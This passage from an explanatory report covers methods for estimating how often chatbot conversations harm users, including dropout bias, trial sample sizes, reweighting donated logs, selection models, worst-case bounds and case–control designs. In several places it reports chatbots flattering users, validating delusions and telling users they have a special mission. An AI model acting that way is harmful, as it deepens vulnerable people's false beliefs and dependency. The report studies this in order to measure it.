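The odds ratio between heavy use and low well-being would be (0.40 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.50) = 1.6 times its true value, by the formula for selection on two factors. It would not be distorted if 32% of heavy users with high well-being had returned instead of 20%. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for dropout, but they acknowledge that it can't remove bias from differences they didn't observe.

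Dropout can also bias estimates upward. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), another study that followed users over time, lost mainly sceptical and disengaged users, which may have exaggerated attachment among those who stayed.

A cohort study can miss people who were harmed before it began. The Character.AI study admitted only people who had used the service for more than a month, and about half had used it for over a year. Someone who had a breakdown in the first three weeks and deleted the app could not take part. If severe harm affected one user in 1,000 each year, the researchers could have expected about one case among their 1,182 participants, and they would have counted it only if they reached that person again.

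### What the month-long trials found

Trials assign people to different chatbots at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. This removes confounding, the problem that people who choose to talk to a chatbot for hours may already be lonelier than others. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with 981 people. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

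For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. Personal topics made people slightly lonelier but less dependent than freely chosen topics did. These comparisons are not purely randomized, because the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, which the type of chatbot affected.

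The best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat beyond a required minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more without either causing the other. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out the season or the holidays as the cause.

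*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial that included such a group. The researchers assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. The paper's title gives the main result for the flattering chatbot. Participants discussed situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which is closer to how ordinary advice might go wrong. Even brief conversations can affect what people do. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

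Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial for AISI. They altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

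Friendlier versions were initially 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the advantage shrank to four points by the twentieth session. Their users were also about six points sadder on average when each week's conversations ended. Friendliness had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. After the month, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

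The researchers also found what they call signals of dependency formation in 23.0% of participants, who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. "Wanting" was a rating of sadness that the week's conversations had finished, and it rose mainly in the last week, when everybody was about to lose access. The figure therefore does not mean that 23% became dependent. Comparing the groups gives a better idea of the effect of friendliness. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

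These trials kept most of their participants. In AISI's, 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed until the final day, and dropout didn't differ between the groups. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a smaller trial, lost 28 of its 183 participants and analysed only the 155 who finished. About 12 of the 28 had been using the chatbot. Leaving them out hardly affects an average, but if one of them left because of a breakdown, the trial missed a severe harm that affected about 1% of its chatbot users.

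### Why trials miss rare harm

If none of the 1,000 people in a trial is severely harmed, then by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be 2.7 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. AISI's trial gave its 1,996 participants a button for reporting harm during a conversation, and they used it only for technical problems. That result is consistent with a rate of up to 0.15% over four weeks, and a participant who was becoming deluded would have had no reason to press the button.

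OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, researchers would need a sample of about 4,300 people to expect three cases. They would need far more people to show that a chatbot caused the cases. Suppose that 26.6 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year without using a chatbot, and that using one doubles the risk. A trial would need to follow two groups of about 88,000 people each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the chatbot raised the risk by only 10%, each group would need about six million people.

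Participants in these trials also used chatbots fairly lightly. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes. By contrast, one person who donated chat logs to Moore and colleagues had exchanged more than 121,000 messages with a chatbot. Trials with such light use can't show what happens to people who talk to chatbots for many hours at a time.

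Trials may leave out the people most at risk. Researchers often exclude anyone with a history of psychosis or a recent suicidal crisis, for good ethical reasons. If 5% of users are especially vulnerable and suffer 80% of the harm, a trial that excludes them will measure a rate of about 0.02% when the true rate is 0.1%. Before it began, AISI's trial excluded people who failed tests of attention or engagement, and someone in the early stages of psychosis might well fail them.

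The participants who remain in these trials are volunteers. AISI recruited on Prolific, and OpenAI and MIT used CloudResearch, a similar site, and paid participants $100 for completing the study, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Random assignment makes the groups within a trial comparable, but it doesn't make them representative of people who use chatbots at home.

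### Linking conversations to health records

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, propose that clinicians report suspected cases as they arise, invite patients to donate their chats and, where possible, link the chats to health records showing hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Morrin and colleagues hope this will move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes".

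Collecting only suspected cases would not give researchers the total number of users they need to calculate a rate, and patients who donate their chats select themselves. Researchers could ask a random sample of adults for permission to link their chats and health records before any of them comes to harm. If a participant stopped answering questionnaires because he was hospitalized with a delusion, his health records would still include the admission. Among 100,000 participants, about 27 would develop a psychotic disorder each year even if chatbots had no effect, and researchers could compare their earlier conversations with those of participants who stayed well.

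## Reweighting, bounds and sensitivity analysis

Most existing chat logs come from volunteers, and researchers can't go back and choose the donors at random. They can only correct the results afterwards, using what they know or assume about who donated.

### Weighting donors by how much they chat

Suppose an assistant has 10 million users. It has harmed 0.5% of its heavy users, who make up 10% of the total, and 0.05% of its light users, who make up the other 90%. The true rate is therefore 0.095%, or 9,500 people.

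Suppose 10,000 users donate their logs, and 80% of them are heavy users. If harm doesn't affect who donates within either group, the logs will include 40 harmed heavy users and one harmed light user. The raw rate is 0.41%, more than four times the true rate.

Post-stratification corrects this by calculating a rate for each group and then combining the groups in their true proportions:

0.10 × 0.5% + 0.90 × 0.05% = 0.095%

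Inverse-probability weighting gets the same result by letting each donor stand for several users. One heavy user in 125 donated, so each heavy donor counts as 125 people. One light user in 4,500 donated, so each light donor counts as 4,500:

40 × 125 + 1 × 4,500 = 9,500 harmed people

The second method is more convenient when researchers want to adjust for many characteristics at once, such as age, country and hours of use. They set each person's chance of selection in a designed sample, but with volunteers they have to estimate it. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) explains how to do this from known population totals or from a separate random survey that recorded the same characteristics.

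Weighting makes estimates less precise. By a standard approximation (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares), the 10,000 donors give the same precision as a random sample of about 2,460. Nearly half of the 9,500 comes from a single light user. The estimate would have been 0.05% if that person had not donated and 0.14% if a second such user had.

Researchers also need to weight their sample to the right population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a survey of AI users in which several ways of weighting to AI users gave similar estimates. Weighting to the general population instead moved the estimates by 3.6 percentage points on average and cut the effective sample size from about 1,800 to about 620.

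### When harm itself affects who donates

Suppose that, in each group, harmed people are 50 times as likely to donate as the others, and that 80% of the 10,000 donors are still heavy users. The logs now include about 1,606 harmed heavy users (20.1% of heavy donors) and 49 harmed light users (2.4% of light donors). The weighted estimate is:

0.10 × 20.1% + 0.90 × 2.4% ≈ 4.2%

Weighting lowers the estimate from the raw rate of 16.6%, but the result is still 44 times too high. It implies about 420,000 harmed people when there are 9,500.

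The assumption that failed is that, among people with the same characteristics, harm has no effect on who donates. Statisticians call such selection "ignorable". *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) calls the name unfortunate, because analysts can't ignore the selection. The method also assumes that everyone has some chance of taking part. People who have deleted their whole chat history have no chance, and weighting can't account for a group with no members in the sample.

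Adding age, sex and region to the weights would not help much if they have little to do with why harmed people donate. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) describes a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by these three characteristics barely reduced the bias. Weighting by support group membership would be more useful, but researchers would need to know how many harmed and unharmed users belong to such a group.

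Weighting can fail even with good data. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examines a survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of adults, of whom 47% took part. Official records showed the earnings and employment of everyone invited, so the researchers knew the right answers. Weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling left substantial bias and sometimes increased it. Among people offered the largest rewards for taking part, the survey overstated the true job-loss figure of 9.1% by 2.1 percentage points before weighting and by 4.6 points after it.

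Researchers can sometimes check part of the assumption. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied 767 weekly ChatGPT users who had already donated their chat histories. In a later study, 425 of them donated records of their paid online work. Those who declined used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who agreed. This is mildly reassuring about selection at the second request, but all 767 had agreed to the first, so the comparison leaves out people who never donate anything.

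### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s for samples in which unmeasured traits affect both who takes part and the outcome. It describes donation and harm with two linked equations. In a simple version for a yes-or-no harm:

a person donates if a + b × payment + u > 0

a person has suffered harm if c + e > 0

Here u stands for all unmeasured factors that make someone willing to donate, and e for all unmeasured factors that make harm more likely. The two may be correlated, and the model estimates that correlation together with the overall rate of harm.

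To do this reliably, researchers need something that affects whether people donate but not whether they are harmed, ideally a payment set at random. Suppose they invite 200,000 users and offer half of them $5 and the other half $50. If the true rate of harm is 0.1%, each half includes about 100 harmed people.

| Payment | Donors | Harmed donors | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1,000 | 22 | 2.2% |
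| $50 | 5,000 | 50 | 1.0% |

The offers were assigned at random, so the difference between 2.2% and 1.0% is evidence of selection. The larger payment brought in 4,000 extra donors, of whom only 0.7% had suffered harm. People who were harder to persuade were less likely to have suffered harm, so the rate is probably even lower among the 95% who refused even $50.

How much lower the rate is depends on an assumption about people nobody has observed. Heckman's model usually assumes that u and e follow bell curves, and here that gives about 0.1%, the correct rate. Assuming instead that harm falls in a straight line as people become less willing to donate gives a rate below zero from the same numbers. Chance also affects the result, since 27 harmed people among the $5 donors instead of 22 would lower the bell-curve estimate to about 0.07%.

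The payment or reminder also has to change how many people donate. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes a survey of researchers whose organisers randomised rewards and reminders to make this correction possible. The response rate was 1.9% with neither and about 4.5% with both. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) randomly varied the consent screens for donating questions put to a Swiss chatbot about upcoming ballots. Of 205 participants, 91.7% donated, and neither a clearer label nor more control over the data made a detectable difference. The screens therefore couldn't have provided the random variation in donation that a selection model needs.

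### How selection models have performed

The Norwegian survey also randomised its rewards, which ranged from nothing to a 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Before the lockdown, 57% of adults had a job, but Heckman's model estimated 83% and a linear version estimated 77%.

Dutz and colleagues traced the failure to two kinds of nonparticipants. Some saw the invitation but decided the reward was too small, and they tended to earn more than participants. Others apparently never saw it, and they tended to earn less. The rewards brought in more of the first kind, so a model based on rewards alone wrongly treated everyone else as similar to them. People who responded only after a late reminder earned less, which helped reveal the problem. A new model that used both rewards and reminders came closer to the truth.

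Chat donation probably has the same complication. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study in which about 80% of people said they were willing to donate data, but only about a third of those willing succeeded. A larger payment might persuade people who care about their privacy, but it would do less to recruit people who can't work out how to export a file or are too unwell to try.

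At least one study has applied a Heckman model to donated chatbot logs. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, of whom 237 also donated chats. People were more likely to donate if they had lower well-being, were single, or disclosed more about themselves to chatbots. After the correction, users with a larger share of companionship conversations still had lower well-being.

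The correction is weak, however. The researchers offered every donor the same $20, so the payment can't help separate donation from well-being. They predicted donation from age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but all of these also appear in their main equation for well-being. Because the model has no variable that affects donation alone, the correction depends on the assumed bell curves. It also can't account for donors choosing which conversations to share. The study estimates a link between companionship and well-being, so it doesn't provide a corrected rate of harm.

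### Manski's worst-case bounds

Instead of assuming anything about the people who are missing, researchers can work out every rate that the data allow. The lowest possible rate assumes that nobody outside the sample has suffered harm, and the highest assumes that everybody has. For the 10 million users, of whom 10,000 donated and 1,655 of those had suffered harm:

lowest rate = 1,655 / 10,000,000 ≈ 0.017%

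highest rate = (1,655 + 9,990,000) / 10,000,000 ≈ 99.9%

The gap between the two limits equals the share of people who didn't take part. In the Norwegian survey, this was about 53%, and the bounds for employment ran from 30% to 83%. That range contained the true figure of 57% but would have been too wide to be much use to a government. If 99.9% of users don't donate, the upper limit is at least 99.9%, which is useless. The lower limit is just the minimum count that any list of genuine cases provides.

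The statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys in 1953 but gave up on them because they were often very wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The economist Charles Manski revived the idea in 1989 and used the bounds as a starting point for adding assumptions one at a time. A larger sample makes each limit more precise but doesn't bring the two closer together, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains. Narrowing the gap requires different data, with fewer people missing.

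In the Character.AI study, 237 of the 1,131 people surveyed, about one in five, donated conversations. Of these donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. Because the other people's conversations are unknown, the share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 19% to 98%.

One plausible assumption can narrow the bounds a great deal. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health services had tested at most 1.7% of people in Illinois, New York and Italy, so worst-case bounds on the infection rate were more than 98 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, assumed that tested people were at least as likely to have had the virus as untested people, since doctors mostly tested those with symptoms. This assumption lowered the upper bound for Illinois to 51.7%.

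For donated logs, the equivalent assumption is that donors in each group are at least as likely to have suffered harm as non-donors. Under this assumption, the weighted figure of 4.2% is a valid upper limit, even though it was a very poor estimate. The true rate then lies between 0.017% and 4.2%, ignoring sampling error.

This assumption can also be wrong. If the most deluded users distrust researchers and refuse to donate, the true rate could be above 4.2%. Dutz and colleagues made a similar assumption in Norway and chose its direction based on how people had responded to the rewards. The resulting bounds excluded the true value for all six outcomes.

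### Trying a range of selection ratios

A sensitivity analysis shows how the estimate changes with an assumption that nobody can check. For donated logs, the natural choice is the selection ratio. Within each group, researchers divide the odds of harm among donors by the assumed ratio, convert the result back into a rate, and then weight the groups as before. In the example, this gives:

| Assumed selection ratio | Estimated rate of harm | Harmed users |
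|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 420,000 |
| 5 | 0.93% | 93,000 |
| 10 | 0.47% | 47,000 |
| 50 | 0.095% | 9,500 |
| 100 | 0.048% | 4,800 |
| 150 | 0.032% | 3,200 |

The table stops at 150 because a ratio above about 156 is impossible for the heavy users. At that ratio, every harmed heavy user would already have donated.

Researchers can then ask which ratio would overturn their conclusion. Suppose they want to claim that the assistant has harmed at least one user in 1,000. The claim holds only if the ratio is below about 47, so readers can focus on whether the ratio could plausibly be that high. When Claude's users chose which conversations to rate, the odds of an adopted false belief were 21 times as high as in a random sample. A ratio of 21 would give a rate of 0.23% here, so the claim would hold. But a project that recruits through a support group could easily have a ratio in the hundreds or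 thousands.

The ratio may also differ between groups. Light users, for example, may be less likely to hear about the project. If the ratio is 10 among light users and 50 among heavy users, the rate is 0.27%, nearly three times what it would be if both ratios were 50. A careful analysis would therefore vary the two ratios separately.

Expressing the assumption as a ratio also makes unreasonable values easier to spot. Yiadom and Andridge (2024), in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, took a method that describes selection by a hard-to-interpret number from 0 to 1 and translated that number into how strongly the odds of taking part depend on the outcome. They found that values above 0.5 often implied unrealistic behaviour. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) assumes limits on how selective COVID-19 testing was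 and calculates the range of infection rates consistent with them. Stricter limits gave much narrower ranges but, according to the paper, were less credible.

Rare harms are especially sensitive to selection. *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete data via unmeasured confounding* (2023) tested a survey that asked students in Edinburgh whether they had ever had sex. Under the assumptions it tried, nonresponse could have shifted the estimate by at most about 3% of its value. By contrast, the highest estimate in the table above is more than 100 times the lowest.

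Nobody appears to have published worst-case bounds or a table of selection ratios for the rate of harm in donated chat logs.

### Comparing cases with ordinary users

Donated logs are better suited to finding what distinguishes conversations that end in harm. Researchers can use a case–control design, keeping the harmed donors as cases and comparing them with controls drawn from the assistant's ordinary users, ideally at random. The cases can be heavily overrepresented without distorting the odds ratio, as long as the behaviour being studied didn't affect who entered either group.

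Suppose that the assistant told the user they had a special mission in 80% of the cases' logs and 20% of the controls'. The odds ratio is:

(80 / 20) / (20 / 80) = 16

The comparison can't show how common harm is, because the researchers decided how many cases and controls to include. *A Unified Three-Stage Weighting Framework for Causal Inference and Mediation Analysis* (2026) explains that estimating the risk in the whole population therefore requires outside information. If a random survey has put the prevalence at 0.1%, a million users would divide up as follows:

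| | Harmed | Not harmed | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant talked of a special mission | 800 | 199,800 | 0.4% |
| It did not | 200 | 799,200 | 0.025% |

If the prevalence were 0.01%, both risks would be about a tenth as large, but the odds ratio would still be 16. Researchers can therefore learn which behaviours go with harm even when they are unsure how common harm is.

A percentage is hard to interpret without controls. Morrin and colleagues judged delusions to be clearly present in 102 reports and found that the chatbot had validated the person's belief in 50 (49%) of them. The odds ratio is about 1 if chatbots also endorse a mistaken belief for 49% of ordinary users, but about 18 if they do so for only 5%.

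No case–control study of harm from chatbot conversations appears to have been published by early December 2026. In October, Bergson and colleagues wrote that, apart from the Danish records, the evidence on AI psychosis was mainly case reports, viewpoints and simulated experiments. The 19 logs that Moore and colleagues collected could supply some of the cases for such a study.

The closest comparison of donated logs is *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), which covers 195 people with at least moderate depression symptoms and 571 with milder ones or none. The first group had more conversations about mental health (5.7% compared with 3.1%) and chatted more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% compared with 9.7%). ChatGPT had almost the same overall sycophancy scores with both groups and was about equally likely to suggest professional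 help. The researchers didn't look for people whom ChatGPT had harmed, and they say they can't tell whether using it affected anyone's symptoms. But the study shows that researchers can collect complete histories from hundreds of people without asking for bad experiences.

### Choosing the controls

Controls should come from the population that produced the cases, which means users of the same assistant in the same months. Otherwise, a difference between model versions could look like a cause of harm. A public collection such as WildChat would be a poor source, because most of its users appear only once.

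Paid volunteers are easier to recruit than a random sample but may differ from other users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and describes these workers as an unrepresentative convenience sample. Such workers may use ChatGPT mainly for their jobs. If so, almost anyone who chats about personal matters would look unusual compared with them, whether or not the chats did harm.

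The length of the logs can also create a false difference between cases and controls. Suppose the assistant makes a certain remark at random in one reply out of 1,000. A case's log of 10,000 replies will almost certainly contain it, while a control's log of 100 replies has about a 10% chance. Researchers could avoid this by comparing the same number of replies from each person. Choosing only controls who chat as much as the cases do is riskier, because if flattery harms people partly by keeping them talking, this would hide some of flattery's effect.

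Selection among the cases can still distort the comparison. If harmed users whose assistant spoke of a special mission were four times as likely to donate as other harmed users, because the assistant was so clearly to blame, the true odds ratio would be 4, not 16. *Bounding bias due to selection* (2018) gives simple formulas for how far selection could shift such a result, so researchers can report how strong selection would have to be to account for the whole association.

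### Which came first

Reverse causation is harder to deal with. A man who is already deluded may write that God has chosen him, and the assistant may agree. Ordinary users rarely write such things, so endorsed delusions would be far more common among the cases even if the assistant's agreement had made nobody worse. In the model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to donated logs, users' delusional messages had a much stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot's had on users.

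Researchers can reduce the problem by counting only what the assistant wrote before the user's first sign of delusion. This requires complete logs, not single conversations. They can also use controls who expressed similar beliefs but came to no harm. That comparison would show whether the assistant's replies matter once someone already holds such a belief, though it would miss any part the assistant played in starting it.

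Neither approach can rule out that the illness began before it showed in the chat. Early symptoms may lead someone to ask odd questions, which may draw odd replies. Medical records or interviews with relatives could help date the first symptoms, but researchers would need to collect them for the controls too.
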